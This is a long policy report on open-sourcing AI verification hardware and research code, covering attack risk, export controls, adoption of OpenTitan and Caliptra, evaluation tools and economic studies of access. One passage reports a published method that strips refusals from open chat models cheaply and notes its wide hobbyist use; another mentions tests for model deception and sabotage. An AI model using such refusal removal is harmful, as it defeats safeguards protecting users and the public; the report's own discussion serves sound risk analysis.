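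But they did not think it mattered as much as other things. The availability of design information got a weight of 0.35, while the other four factors, such as the difficulty of the attack and the access it requires to the supply chain, got between 0.69 and 0.75. In the formula for how easy an attack is, changing a design from closed to open raises the result by about 8%. Changing the attack from one that only a state could carry out to one that a hobbyist could manage raises it by about 31%. (A later step in the formula can magnify both differences.)

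Hepp and colleagues scored six attacks between 2.17 and 7.36. The worst was on a closed design that kept its keys in unprotected memory. Two attacks that hid a malicious circuit in a chip scored almost the same, 4.15 for an open design and 4.16 for a closed one, although they differed in other ways too. The scores are all expert opinion. A better study would give the design files to some teams but not others, and time both groups.

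### Projects that closed their code

Some organisations have decided that AI makes open code too dangerous. Cal.com, which makes scheduling software, closed the source code of its main product in April 2026 after five years as an open-source company. In *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*, Pumfleet (2026) gave security as the only reason and said an open version called Cal.diy would remain for hobbyists.

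It's FOSS objected that closing code mainly reduces the number of people who can report problems, and noted that outside researchers found Heartbleed and Log4Shell, two of the most serious flaws in open software. These examples also support the other side, because Heartbleed had been in public code for about two years before anyone reported it, and Log4Shell for about eight.

NHS England began closing its public repositories in May 2026, after receiving reports of flaws found with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. *Open by Default After AI* (Kimmich and John, 2026) reports that estimates of the number closed ranged from nearly 200 to over 850, and that independent researchers had already archived the code. LWN's *Eden* reports that Terence Eden, who formerly worked on open technology for the NHS, objected that most of the repositories hold things like data sets, guidance and internal tools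 that could not realistically cause a security incident.

The British government soon advised public bodies to do the opposite. Its guidance, *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*, accepts that AI shortens the time between a flaw's discovery and an attack, and that source code can speed up an attacker's analysis. But it treats slow repairs as the bigger danger and recommends keeping code open by default. Attackers can also study running services and compiled programs without the source.

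Closing code because one powerful model is dangerous may not help for long. Kimmich and John cite the UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 finding that the best downloadable models were only four to five months behind closed ones on cyber tasks.

These arguments are convincing for online services, whose owners can install a repair the same day, but less so for chips. AI helps both attackers and defenders find flaws in firmware and RTL, but only defenders can use it before the chip exists. A team that scans its RTL heavily and publishes it before manufacture gets most of the benefit. A company that suddenly publishes the RTL of a chip already in thousands of servers makes flaws easy for attackers to find and has no easy way to repair them. AI makes less difference to an enclosure, because someone still has to buy the device and cut it open.

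### American export rules and published designs

The second harm is the spread of dangerous technology. Even a design with no security flaws might be useful to a foreign army or a rival country's chip industry, which is why the United States controls exports of some technical information as well as chips.

Published information is mostly outside those controls. The Export Administration Regulations (15 CFR 734.7) exclude unclassified technology and software made available to the public without restrictions on further distribution. Posting files on a public website counts as publication, as does presenting them at an open conference or putting them in a public library. Submitting a paper to a journal also counts if the author intends it to become public.

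Rival governments might prefer private inspections, but a company that showed controlled, unpublished RTL to a Chinese inspector might need an export licence, even if the meeting took place in California. It would generally not need one to put the same files on a public website.

The exclusion covers only information, so nobody can use it to ship a controlled chip. An American engineer who helps a Chinese factory make advanced chips may also need a licence, even if the whole design is public. Encryption software has its own conditions, which published source code can usually meet, but a developer who invents non-standard cryptography must also notify the government. A guarantee processor that used standard algorithms would avoid that step.

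### The dispute over RISC-V

Some American politicians think the rules are too generous to open hardware. Their main target has been RISC-V, an open instruction set (the list of basic commands a processor understands). OpenTitan and many Chinese chips use it. In October 2023 Reuters reported that members of Congress from both parties wanted the government to restrict American work on RISC-V that might help China. They feared that China was using open collaboration to get around export controls.

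RISC-V International, which maintains the standard, replied that RISC-V was an open standard like Ethernet, and that governments had never restricted such standards in this way. The organization had already moved its legal home to Switzerland, partly to reassure members worried about politics. In April 2024 the Commerce Department told lawmakers that it was reviewing the risks but also had to avoid harming American companies that take part in international standards groups.

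An instruction set specifies much less than a chip design. Anyone who wants to build a RISC-V processor still has to write or obtain the RTL, license the other parts and find a factory. Restricting American participation in RISC-V would mainly stop American engineers from influencing the standard, since the specification is already on Chinese computers.

Publishing the design of a guarantee processor would give China more than an instruction set does, but probably little that it doesn't already have. Small open processors already exist, including ones from Chinese researchers, and advanced manufacturing is a bigger obstacle for Chinese AI than the design of security chips. The circuits around the processor could be more useful to rivals. A flexHEG may need fast encryption hardware, and a good open design for it could help anyone who builds large AI clusters. A funder worried about rivals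 should therefore examine these circuits most closely.

A government could also use the technology against its own people. The Survival and Flourishing Fund wanted such mechanisms only in a form that addresses concerns about privacy and regulatory overreach. Permissive licences cannot guarantee this, because they let anyone take the published firmware, remove the protections for owners, and put the result in chips that report on their users. But a government with the money to do this at scale could probably write its own firmware, so publication would save it time rather than give it a new power.

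### When safety research makes AI more capable

Research code raises a similar worry. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains an AI model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017, partly as a way to make AI do what people want. OpenAI later used the method to train ChatGPT, whose success led companies to invest far more in AI. Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work, has argued that it did more good than harm and that others would soon have developed something similar, though no one can test what would have happened without it.

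Safety research can also help people misuse existing models. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues studied how chat models refuse harmful requests and found a simple change that largely stopped 13 open models from refusing. The change cost less than $5 in computing for a model with 70 billion parameters. The researchers argued that publication added little risk because people could already remove these refusals by retraining a model. Hobbyists have since used the method widely, so it did make misuse easier, even if it didn't make anything new possible.

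Most verification hardware carries less of this risk. Location verifiers and counters that record how many operations a chip has performed do not make AI models more capable. The worry is greater for tools that help AI do difficult technical work, which is why ARIA planned to keep the results of its cancelled machine-learning award secret.

### Deciding part by part

A funder can decide on each part of a release separately, asking who would gain from publishing it, how soon, and whether anyone could repair a fault.

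| Part | Who gains | How soon | Can anyone repair a fault? | Sensible default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location protocol | Everyone who has to implement it | At once | Usually, with an update | Publish |
| Firmware | Owners, reviewers and attackers | Within days, with AI | Yes, if someone maintains it | Publish and pay for maintenance |
| RTL before manufacture | Mainly reviewers | Before attackers have a target | Yes, cheaply | Publish, then wait for reviews |
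| RTL of a chip already in use | Reviewers and attackers | Within days, with AI | Often only by replacing the chip | Review privately first |
| Detector positions and alarm thresholds | Mainly attackers | As soon as they have a device | Rarely, without a new enclosure | Withhold |
| Fast encryption and network circuits | Other chip designers, including rivals | After they design and make a chip | Repair does not undo copying | Assess before funding |
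| Code that makes AI more capable | AI developers and misusers | Within days | Repair does not undo copying | Assess before funding |

The British guidance on open code adds a useful rule for exceptions. Anyone who wants to keep code closed should briefly explain in writing who the attacker is, what publication would add to the attacker's abilities, and how this could realistically lead to harm. The exception should be narrow and expire unless someone renews it.

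For the enclosure company, such an account might describe a smuggling ring that could not afford to destroy dozens of AI chips to find the detectors. That would justify keeping the detectors' positions private. If the attacker is a government that can buy as many enclosures as it likes, the positions might stay secret for only a few months. The funder would then do better to pay for an enclosure that is hard to open even for an attacker who has the drawings.

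## Have open security chips been adopted?

Two open roots of trust, OpenTitan and Caliptra, are now in commercial products. They are the closest precedents for open verification hardware, because both are small security designs that large companies paid for even though anyone can copy them. But both met a need their buyers already had, and a location verifier may not have such buyers.

### OpenTitan took more than six years

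Google started OpenTitan in 2018 with lowRISC, a spin-out from Cambridge's computer science department, and other partners, and announced it in November 2019. According to the University of Cambridge, the first commercial-quality chip took five years of work and investment by a coalition that includes Google, Nuvoton, Winbond, Rivos and zeroRISC.

According to the timeline on OpenTitan's website, the partners froze the RTL in June 2023, had validated chips in February 2024 and began production in February 2025. In *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon*, Google (2025) expected the chip to reach its Chromebook laptops later that year. The first Chromebooks with the chip shipped in March 2026, more than six years after the project was announced and 33 months after the RTL was frozen. The flexHEG grants allowed 12 months for a prototype, so a grantee that wanted to turn its prototype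 into a product chip would need other funding for most of the development time.

Chromebooks are still the main use. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) also reported that work was under way to put the chip in Google's data centres, with deployment expected later in 2026. Rivos, a chip start-up, built a version of OpenTitan into a larger chip and announced in October 2025 that it had securely provisioned the chip, which means giving it its keys and identity.

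By March 2026 the project had more than 275 contributors, and the number of recorded code changes had grown from 2,500 at launch to over 29,200. Some contributors may have made only minor corrections, but five years of work by engineers at several companies must total far more than the 10 to 40 person-years that Petrie and Aarne estimate for an open guarantee processor. Their estimate is plausible only if the team building the processor reuses most of an existing design.

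Google already used a root of trust in Chromebooks before OpenTitan. *Tock* (2026), a history of an open-source operating system for small chips, lists that earlier chip, Ti50, among the system's early adopters. OpenTitan therefore filled an existing role in a product Google controlled, so its open licence explains little about why Chromebooks contain a root of trust.

The licence better explains the help Google got. Google says that working in the open lets companies share maintenance, engineers keep their expertise when they change employers, and academics study the design. It adds that a buyer can choose between suppliers or arrange to have the chip made. So far that choice is mostly theoretical, since Nuvoton makes the first chip and Google is the customer for both uses it has announced.

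Independent testing may have helped too. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)* describes how the German research institute worked with the design teams to test engineering and production chips, assuming a strong attacker. The tests led to several improvements. A company can arrange the same kind of test for a closed chip under a confidentiality agreement, so this doesn't show that openness was necessary. But the open design lets another laboratory repeat the work without asking Google.

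### lowRISC's first chip stalled

lowRISC had tried to make an open chip before. It began in 2014 with a plan for a complete open-source system-on-chip, a single chip with most of the parts of a computer, that could run Linux and sell in volume on a cheap development board. The team released several versions that ran on FPGAs. The chip never reached volume production, and by 2019 lowRISC had moved on to OpenTitan.

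This comparison is useful because both projects had open licences and were looked after by the same non-profit, lowRISC. But nobody was waiting to put the first chip into a product, and anyone who wanted a small, cheap Linux computer could already buy a Raspberry Pi. The comparison isn't perfect, because a chip that runs Linux is more ambitious than a security chip, and lowRISC had much less money for it. It is also hard to separate the effect of the money from the effect of having a buyer, since Google brought both to the security chip.

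An open chip can exist without a customer as large as Google. Anyone can buy Huang's Baochip on an evaluation board, according to Hackaday's *Baochip-1x* (2026). That is enough for developers and hobbyists who want a chip they can inspect, but a verification scheme would need tens of thousands of devices in data centres whose owners may have no interest in chip design.

### Caliptra began with two large customers

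Caliptra is a root of trust that a chipmaker builds into its own processor, storage controller or network chip. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA developed it through the Open Compute Project, an industry body that shares data-centre designs. SiliconANGLE (2022) reported the announcement on 18 October. The CHIPS Alliance, a Linux Foundation project for open chip designs, now hosts the code.

In the Open Compute Project's *Cloud security integrating trust into every chip*, Caliptra's founders explained the launch in terms of transparency, consistency and shared security work. SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra* gives a more commercial account. Microsoft and Google wanted different roots of trust inside the chips they bought, and AMD, which sells to both, tried to get them to agree on one. After talking to engineers on the project, SemiAnalysis expected Microsoft and Google to require Caliptra in all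 the processors, network chips and storage controllers they bought for their data centres. This was a forecast, not a published purchasing rule, but a supplier that heard it would have had a strong reason to adopt the design.

Menting (2025), in *How Open-Source Frameworks Are Quietly Displacing Proprietary Security IP Blocks*, reaches a similar conclusion. Cloud companies want a standard root of trust at low cost, and developing their own closed ones would be expensive and annoy their hardware suppliers. Menting thinks these suppliers have little choice but to follow the cloud companies in adopting open designs.

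The founders kept the design small so that they could agree on it. In the version 2.0 specification, CHIPS Alliance (2025) puts its area at about a quarter of a square millimetre on a modern process, or roughly 0.03% of an NVIDIA H100. The design's RTL and firmware both use the Apache 2.0 licence. The specification leaves out the foundry's components, analog circuits, physical countermeasures, testing after manufacture and certification, so each chipmaker has to handle those itself.

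Caliptra's narrow scope partly explains its speed. The CHIPS Alliance presentation *Caliptra* (2025) dates version 1.0 to February 2024, 16 months after the announcement. OpenTitan took 43 months from announcement to frozen RTL, but its partners were designing a complete chip. Caliptra also benefited from their work, since it reuses parts of OpenTitan, according to lowRISC's *OpenTitan ships in Chromebooks*.

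### Who controls an open design

Anyone can contribute to Caliptra, but a committee of the four founding companies decides major technical questions by a three-quarters vote. Any three of them can outvote the fourth, and a small company that depends on the design has no vote. The committee also controls the Caliptra trademark.

The trademark matters because the founders wanted every chip to contain the same version of the code. Hemaprabhu Jayanna, an AMD security director quoted by SemiAnalysis, said the project was about consistency rather than differentiation. Apache 2.0 lets anyone modify the code, but it gives them no right to call the result Caliptra. A funder that wanted every open location verifier to behave the same way could also use a trademark.

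Tock had no such control over the companies that used it. One adopter found Tock too general for its product and split off its own version. Another tried it for a few months and then wrote a different operating system for the root of trust in its servers. Neither outcome is a failure for an operating system, but ten incompatible versions of a location verifier would be awkward for a regulator.

Caliptra's founders also share the work of checking the design. *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025) describes how engineers from the founding companies test each release, outside firms check it using mathematical methods, and the project publishes the testbenches and coverage reports. In August, CHIPS Alliance (2026) listed a talk about new tests for version 2.2 that lowRISC, Google, Microsoft and others wrote together. lowRISC is therefore useful to both projects, which suggests that paying a steward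 to maintain several related designs could work. The designs still have flaws despite this checking.

### Which chips contain Caliptra

It is hard to find out how many chips contain Caliptra. The CHIPS Alliance specification lists Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and AMD's server chips as committed users, which only shows that the companies planned to use it. In October 2025 Bryankel, writing for Microsoft, reported "broad adoption" but named no products. In November 2026 MacDonald and colleagues wrote that Caliptra was in production.

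StorageNewsletter's *ScaleFlux Unveils 3 New SoC Controllers* (2024) reported on the FC5116, a solid-state drive controller that contains Caliptra. DBTA's *ScaleFlux to Accelerate Innovation with Expanded Storage and Memory Technology* called it the first of its kind and reported that customers should be able to start production in 2025. Menting was therefore wrong to write in December 2025 that no vendor had yet announced a product line with Caliptra. Axiado also builds Caliptra into its server-security chips. ASPEED, a leading maker of chips that manage servers remotely, has Caliptra products too, according to a press release from PUFsecurity (2026), one of its suppliers. These products appear to include the AST2700, which an *AST2700 Enablement Guide* for developers describes as having a Caliptra root of trust.

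These are mostly storage and server-management chips. None of the announcements mentions an NVIDIA AI chip, the product Longview most wanted verification hardware to work with. Menting notes that NVIDIA helped found Caliptra but has its own closed root of trust for each family of chips. Joining an open project is much easier for a chipmaker than replacing a part that already works.

Other companies sell what Caliptra leaves out. PUFsecurity sells the circuits that create and store a chip's secrets. Rambus sells a closed security product that sits beside an unmodified Caliptra core and adds protected memory, encryption hardware, drivers and defences against physical attacks. EE World's *Side-channel protection meets open-source silicon trust* points out that an open specification alone does not get a chip certified or into production. Certification therefore seems to help adoption mainly by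 giving suppliers something to sell to chipmakers that want the open core but lack the staff to do the remaining work.

### White Rabbit: a public laboratory as first customer

CERN's White Rabbit is a better precedent for publicly funded hardware because its first customer was a laboratory rather than a technology company. CERN started the project in 2008 to synchronise the equipment in its particle accelerators. White Rabbit sends time signals over optical fibre, measures the delay on each link and corrects for it, so clocks several kilometres apart agree to within a billionth of a second.

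CERN and its partners published the White Rabbit designs under CERN's open-hardware licence, and companies in several countries, including Spain, Poland and the Netherlands, have sold the equipment. CERN runs its accelerators for decades and didn't want to depend on one supplier. The technology spread to other physics experiments and to finance, where the German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse uses it to timestamp trades. In 2019 the engineering body IEEE added a version of the method to its standard for network clocks, so companies can implement it without using CERN's files.

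The open licence let competing firms sell compatible equipment from the same design, which a closed licence could not easily have done. But CERN also bought the equipment, employed engineers who understood it, and kept improving it. The project still needed a steward after 16 years, and in 2024 CERN set up the White Rabbit Collaboration, a membership organisation that supports users and companies.

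A safety funder can easily copy the licence, but copying CERN's role as a customer is harder because a charity has no data centre in which to install a location verifier. A government that buys its own AI computing could take on that role.

### RISC-V inside closed chips

NVIDIA is one of the largest users of RISC-V, the open instruction set. In the mid-2010s it decided to switch its own small control processors to RISC-V. These processors sit inside NVIDIA's chips and handle jobs such as power management and start-up security. At a RISC-V conference in 2024, NVIDIA estimated that each of its chips contained between 10 and 40 RISC-V cores and that it would ship about a billion cores that year.

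The open standard let NVIDIA design processors to suit each job, add its own instructions, and use compilers and other tools that many companies maintain together. NVIDIA did not have to publish the processor designs, and it hasn't. Customers can read the public list of instructions the cores support, but they can't check how the cores work or whether they do anything else.

Funders who measure success by adoption may end up with chips that outsiders can't inspect. If every AI chipmaker implemented an open location protocol in closed circuits, the chips would all communicate with the same servers, which might be enough for an export regulator that trusts the chipmakers. But a rival government would be no better able to check the chips than before. A funder that wants inspection as well as adoption has to ask for it separately, and may get less adoption as a result.

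### Separating the causes

| Case | Buyer with an existing need | What open terms added | Shared engineering | Testing or standards | Steward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTitan | Google | Help from other firms; possible second suppliers | Coalition members and outside contributors | Evaluation by Fraunhofer AISEC | lowRISC |
| Caliptra | Google and Microsoft | One design that competing chipmakers can all use | Four founders, later joined by others | Outside audits; chipmakers certify their own products | The founders, through the CHIPS Alliance |
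| White Rabbit | CERN | Several firms can sell the same equipment | Laboratories and companies | IEEE standard | CERN |
| RISC-V at NVIDIA | NVIDIA | Freedom to design its own cores | Shared compilers and tools | Public specification | RISC-V International |
| lowRISC's first chip | None | Anyone could study and reuse it | Small team and volunteers | None comparable | lowRISC |

All four successful cases had a buyer with an existing need, and the one that stalled did not. Five cases cannot prove much, especially since successful projects are easier to find. But lowRISC's first chip shows that an open licence and a competent steward are not enough to get a chip adopted.

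The licence's effect on the successful projects is harder to judge, because nobody ran the same project with closed terms. Caliptra is the best evidence that the licence mattered. AMD and NVIDIA would each have been reluctant to put a block owned by the other into their server chips, but Apache 2.0 lets both use the same block without depending on each other. OpenTitan needed openness less, since Google could have kept designing its own closed chips.

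Some chips are adopted before they are opened. Microsoft designed a chip to protect encryption keys, and Kelly (2025), in *Azure Secure Hardware Architecture*, presented it as going into all new servers in Microsoft's Azure cloud that year. Microsoft later released the firmware and announced plans to open the driver and the rest of the software (*Enforcing trust and transparency*). The chip's presence in a great many servers therefore can't be credited to the open licence, because Microsoft had already decided to install it.

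### When the owner is the adversary

Roots of trust protect the companies that buy them. A cloud operator will pay for a chip that can detect whether anyone altered a server's firmware on its way from the factory. A location verifier mostly protects people other than the buyer, and smugglers would pay to have it removed.

The difference affects the chips' design as well as the demand for them. Google advertises that OpenTitan's owners can take full control of the chip and decide when to update it. That appeals to buyers, but an inspector would worry that the owner could replace the verifier's firmware. Caliptra's threat model covers attackers who can probe a chip's pins or disturb its power supply, but excludes those who open the package and strip the chip. This limit is reasonable for most cloud companies, because they control who enters their buildings, but not when the attacker owns the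 building. A team that reuses either design for verification will have to add protection that the original buyers did not ask for and have no reason to help pay for.

Much of the rest should transfer. A funder could keep the first version small, as Caliptra's founders did, and publish the tests with the RTL. It could also pay a steward such as lowRISC, which already knows both designs. The simplest way to address the lack of a buyer may be to build on a part that operators want anyway. Caliptra can sign statements for other parts of the chip it sits in, so software that measures location might use its keys instead of a separate processor. The location check would then cost much less, though operators would still gain little from it.

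Regulation could create the missing demand without naming a particular chip. lowRISC argues that the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is doing this for roots of trust, because its requirements effectively imply such hardware. The law generally bars companies from selling connected products with known exploitable flaws and requires secure updates, and since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting. lowRISC has an obvious interest in reading the law this way, and a manufacturer might find a cheaper way to comply. A rule that required proof of an AI chip's location would leave manufacturers fewer alternatives. Without such a rule or a treaty, a government or large cloud company could still demand verification from its suppliers if it had a reason to.

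### The Scaling Inference Lab

ARIA is now trying to repeat OpenTitan's success with AI hardware. ARIA's *The Scaling Inference Lab* describes a testbed funded by £50 million from ARIA and £20 million from a British government department. CommonAI CIC, a community interest company like lowRISC, runs it. ARIA cites OpenTitan as proof that CommonAI's model and main contributors can take open research to global scale.

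The lab is meant to help start-ups sell AI hardware. A company with a new optical processor or network switch cannot easily show that it works in a full system, because large firms sell closed systems with no place to plug it in. The lab will build complete racks of AI equipment, each with one unproven technology, and let real users run AI models on them. It can then compare how the whole rack performs against commercial products. The first four racks involve Quettaflop AI, Callosum, Oriole Networks and Lumai. ARIA pays for integration and testing, and the partners must match this with money or technical work.

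Using an unproven part in a working rack is a good way to find out whether anyone would want it, and it gives a small company evidence to show a buyer. ARIA's terms look easier for companies than the flexHEG round's, because ARIA emphasises open interfaces between the parts and does not ask partners to publish the parts themselves. As with RISC-V, this could produce compatible products that outsiders cannot inspect, which would be a much bigger problem for a guarantee processor than for a faster switch.

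Like OpenTitan, the lab has a non-profit operator, shared engineering and industrial partners, but it doesn't yet have a major customer like Google. AMD and Tenstorrent, another maker of AI chips, have praised the project but haven't placed orders. ARIA is still recruiting a director, whose job will include working out the lab's long-term funding.

A similar testbed would suit verification hardware. A company could install its location verifier in a real rack, outsiders could try to fool it, and operators could see how it affects performance and maintenance. These tests would address many practical objections an operator might raise. They would not give the operator a reason to buy, so a funder would want to involve a regulator or a public computing centre from the start.

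## Does sharing research code and lowering legal barriers increase use?

Research code should spread more easily than chips because users don't need a factory and can try it in an afternoon. Two open tools for testing AI models have spread, though it is hard to tell how much their openness helped. Economists have measured the effect of access more carefully, but they studied genes, mice and patents rather than safety software.

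### Inspect and Petri

Inspect is a toolkit for evaluating AI models that lets researchers give a model a series of tasks, score the results and keep detailed logs. The UK government's AI Security Institute released it in May 2024 under the MIT licence and uses it for many of its own evaluations. By June 2026, Inspect had more than 240 contributors, according to the AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, and a companion collection offered over 200 ready-made evaluations.

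The most convincing example of adoption is Apollo Research, a safety organisation that already had its own evaluation framework. Apollo retired it after a three-month trial of Inspect, because Inspect had features that Apollo would have needed months to build, such as secure sandboxes where an AI agent can run code without damaging anything else. METR, another evaluator, built its own open-source platform on top of Inspect and contributes code back. Apollo might also have switched to a free closed product, but METR would have found it much harder to build on one and publish the result.

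The AI Security Institute picked these examples itself, and nobody has published a list of organisations that tried Inspect and stopped using it. The institute has also called its tools the world's most widely used government-backed evaluation tools, but there may be few others in that category.

Petri tests AI models for bad behaviour rather than skill. One AI model, the auditor, acts out a scenario with the model being tested, and another, the judge, scores the transcript for behaviour such as deception or sycophancy. Anthropic released Petri in October 2025, also under the MIT licence, after trying it on 14 models with 111 starting instructions. The AI Security Institute later made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research.

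Use by a rival laboratory would be even stronger evidence. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits* reported that Anthropic had used Petri in a collaboration with OpenAI before the public release, so the release can't have caused that use.

In May 2026, Anthropic handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that specialises in AI evaluation (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Anthropic wanted other laboratories to see Petri's results as neutral, which a licence alone could not achieve. OpenAI could already read all the code, but it might still have objected to a competitor choosing the test scenarios. Meridian's founder, JJ Allaire, also created Inspect, which should make the two tools easier to use together but also means that a lot of safety testing now depends on the same few people.

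### Why downloads and stars mislead

Downloads and GitHub stars are the easiest figures to find for open software, but both can greatly overstate use. Many projects test their code automatically after every change, and each test may download all the software the project needs. A project that runs 20 such tests a day can add 7,300 downloads a year to every package it uses. Download counts can also understate use, since a company may download a package once and copy it to hundreds of machines.

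Starring a GitHub repository is free and only bookmarks it, so a person who stars it may never run the code. Some people also buy stars, and Hao He and colleagues identified about six million suspected fake ones from 2019 to 2024. Contributor counts are harder to inflate, but they measure work on the tool rather than use of it.

Counting other projects that depend on the tool is more informative, though an abandoned student project counts as much as METR's platform. Published evaluations that name the tool are better still, because they show that someone used it to produce a result. The best evidence is use by people who had a good alternative, as Apollo did, or a reason to avoid the tool, as a competitor would.

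A download of a location verifier, like a star on a code repository, doesn't show that anyone is using the software, because a chipmaker's engineer may download the files only to see what a rival is doing. A funder should instead ask how many chips outside the grantee's laboratory are being located with the software, and whether any other team has published a test of it.

### Do papers with released code have more influence?

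Even a perfect count of users would not show how much openness increased use, because useful closed tools also attract users. Researchers have tried to estimate this effect by comparing papers published with code or data to papers published without them.

The evidence that sharing code increases its use is weak. Colavizza and colleagues (2024) examined about 122,000 scientific articles and estimated that those with an early public draft had about 20% more citations, and those with data in an online repository had about 4% more. They found no significant effect from sharing code. Citations are a poor measure of reuse, though, because people can run a program for years without citing the paper behind it.

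These comparisons also can't easily separate the effect of sharing from the quality of the work, because careful teams may be more likely both to write good papers and to release their code. Two studies of data sharing by Heather Piwowar and colleagues suggest how large this problem could be. The first, in 2007, covered 85 cancer studies and found 69% more citations for those with public data. The second, in 2013, covered 10,555 studies of gene activity, controlled for many more of their characteristics, and found 9% more. The samples also differed, so better controls may explain only part of the drop.

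In a 2019 study, Edward Raff tried to rebuild the methods of 255 machine-learning papers without looking at their authors' code, and succeeded with 63.5% of them. Papers with released code were not significantly easier to rebuild. This gives little sign that people who release code write clearer papers, but because Raff never used the code, it doesn't show how much the code would have helped.

A better study would need some event that opened up certain work and left similar work closed. Economists have found several such events.

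### Genes under Celera's restrictions

In 1999 the company Celera began to sequence the human genome in competition with the public Human Genome Project. The public project posted its sequences online within 24 hours. Celera published its draft in 2001, but academics could use the data only for non-commercial research and had to agree not to redistribute it. Commercial users had to negotiate a licence, and drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access. The restrictions on each gene ended when the public project also sequenced that gene, and the project had sequenced all of them by 2003.

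Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, compared the 1,682 genes that Celera sequenced first with the other genes sequenced in 2001. From 2001 to 2009, scientists published an average of 1.2 papers on each Celera gene and 2.1 on each of the others. By 2009, laboratories offered diagnostic tests using 3.0% of the Celera genes and 5.4% of the others.

This comparison exaggerates the effect of the restrictions, because the public project had deliberately started with genes of known medical value. Williams therefore adjusted for how much scientists had published about each gene before 2001. This shrank the gap in diagnostic tests to about 1.4 percentage points, or 23% of the average rate for all genes. Across several methods, Williams estimated that the restrictions reduced later research and products by about 20% to 30%.

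One of these methods compared Celera's genes only with each other. The public project freed 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and scientists had shown about equal interest in the two groups beforehand. Annual publications on the two groups soon converged. But scientists had linked fewer of the genes freed in 2003 to diseases or other traits, and this gap lasted throughout the study. It was about what one would expect if an extra year of restrictions prevented a year of research that nobody made up later.

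The restrictions may have deterred even academics, whom Celera formally allowed to use the data. One scientist told Williams she wasn't sure whether she could share it with her graduate students. A company that releases its design under its own licence could create similar doubt, whereas most engineers already know what the MIT licence allows.

The study has two important limits. Some scientists may have worked on other genes, in which case total research fell by less than 20% to 30%. Williams also took Celera's existence as given. The public project moved its target from 2005 to 2003 after Celera began competing with it, so a ban on such restrictions might have delayed the sequencing of the whole genome.

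### Engineered mice

The chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two ways to engineer laboratory mice. Cre-lox lets researchers switch off a gene in chosen tissues, and the "onco" technology produces mice prone to cancer. DuPont initially used its Cre-lox patent to significantly limit academic research. In 1998 and 1999, it signed agreements with the US National Institutes of Health that, according to the American Economic Association, dramatically reduced researchers' costs.

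*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) compared research that built on the affected mice with research that built on other engineered mice, before and after the agreements. In a hypothetical case where citations to papers on the affected mice rose from 10 to 15 a year and citations to papers on the other mice rose from 10 to 12, the estimated effect of the agreements would be three extra citations a year. Williams reports that a 2008 draft of the study found an increase of 20% to 40%.

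New researchers entered the field after the agreements, and the work became more varied. Murray and colleagues attribute much of the increase to people trying new directions. They also found no fall in the number of new engineered mice, although weaker rights could have discouraged people from making them. That is reassuring for funders of academic work, but a company that depends on selling secure enclosures might react differently, because academics have reasons to make mice besides selling them.

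### When a court cancels a patent

Patents are harder to study because valuable inventions attract both patents and imitators. *Patents and Cumulative Innovation* (Galasso and Schankerman, 2015) addresses this problem by using the random assignment of judges in the American court that hears patent appeals. A computer assigns three judges to each case, and a majority decides. The share of cases in which a judge voted to invalidate the patent ranged from 24% to 76% across judges.

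Suppose each judge on one three-judge panel votes to invalidate a patent 30% of the time, and each judge on another does so 50% of the time. If the judges vote independently and the majority decides, the first panel will invalidate about 22% of patents and the second will invalidate half. Patents are assigned to panels at random, so if those sent to panels that invalidate more often later attract more follow-on work, the invalidations are the likely cause.

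Galasso and Schankerman applied this idea to 1,357 rulings from 1983 to 2008. They measured follow-on work by counting citations in other owners' later patents, which must cite relevant earlier patents even after a court has cancelled them. On average, cancelling a patent raised these citations by about 50% over the next five years. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error that implies a 95% range of roughly 3% to 121%. The increase began only after two years, which suggests that firms were developing new inventions rather than reacting to publicity about the case.

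The average is misleading because nearly all of the effect came from small firms building on large firms' patents. When the owner had received more than 102 patents in the previous five years, cancelling a patent raised small firms' citations to it by about 520%. Galasso and Schankerman found no significant effect when the owner was small or medium-sized. Small firms may find it harder to get a licence from a large company because they have few patents of their own to trade.

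The effect also varied by industry. It was large in fields where products combine many patented parts and many different firms own the patents. In one model, cancellation raised citations by 178% in computers and communications and by 203% in electronics, but had no significant effect in drugs, chemicals or mechanical technology. The result for computers held up when Galasso and Schankerman analysed the fields separately, but the result for electronics is uncertain because the estimate turned negative and was not statistically significant.

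Patents that reach this court are also unusually valuable, and those in the study were on average ten years old when the court ruled. The results may not apply to ordinary patents or to unpatented inventions.

### Why gene patents seem to matter less

In contrast to the damage found in the Celera study, Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation*, found that gene patents had, on average, no quantitatively important effect on later scientific research and commercial investment. They linked the gene sequences in successful and unsuccessful US patent applications to this later work. The patented genes already looked more valuable before anyone patented them, which would have made a simple comparison misleading, so the study used two methods to account for the difference.

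| Study | Barrier | Could others get the material without the owner's consent? | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams | Contract terms on gene data | No, until the public project caught up | 20–30% less follow-on work under the restrictions |
| Murray and colleagues | DuPont's terms for engineered mice | Often not | 20–40% more citations after access eased, in an early draft |
| Galasso and Schankerman | Valuable patents that owners defended in court | Yes, they could read the patent | About 50% more citations after cancellation, mostly from small firms |
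| Sampat and Williams | Gene patents | Yes, they could read the patent | Little or no effect |

The most likely explanation is that it matters whether researchers can get the data or materials themselves. Celera controlled the data, and DuPont's terms restricted access to the mice, but a patent has to describe the invention publicly, so an academic can read it and start work. Williams cites surveys by John Walsh and colleagues in which trouble getting materials, data or software led biomedical researchers to change projects.

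Companies have more reason to worry about patents, because an owner is more likely to sue a firm with a product than a university laboratory. That would explain why Galasso and Schankerman found a large effect on small firms. They also studied patents that owners had paid to defend in an appeal court, which few owners of gene patents did. This explanation fits all four studies, but it is easy to find one that fits four results once they are known.

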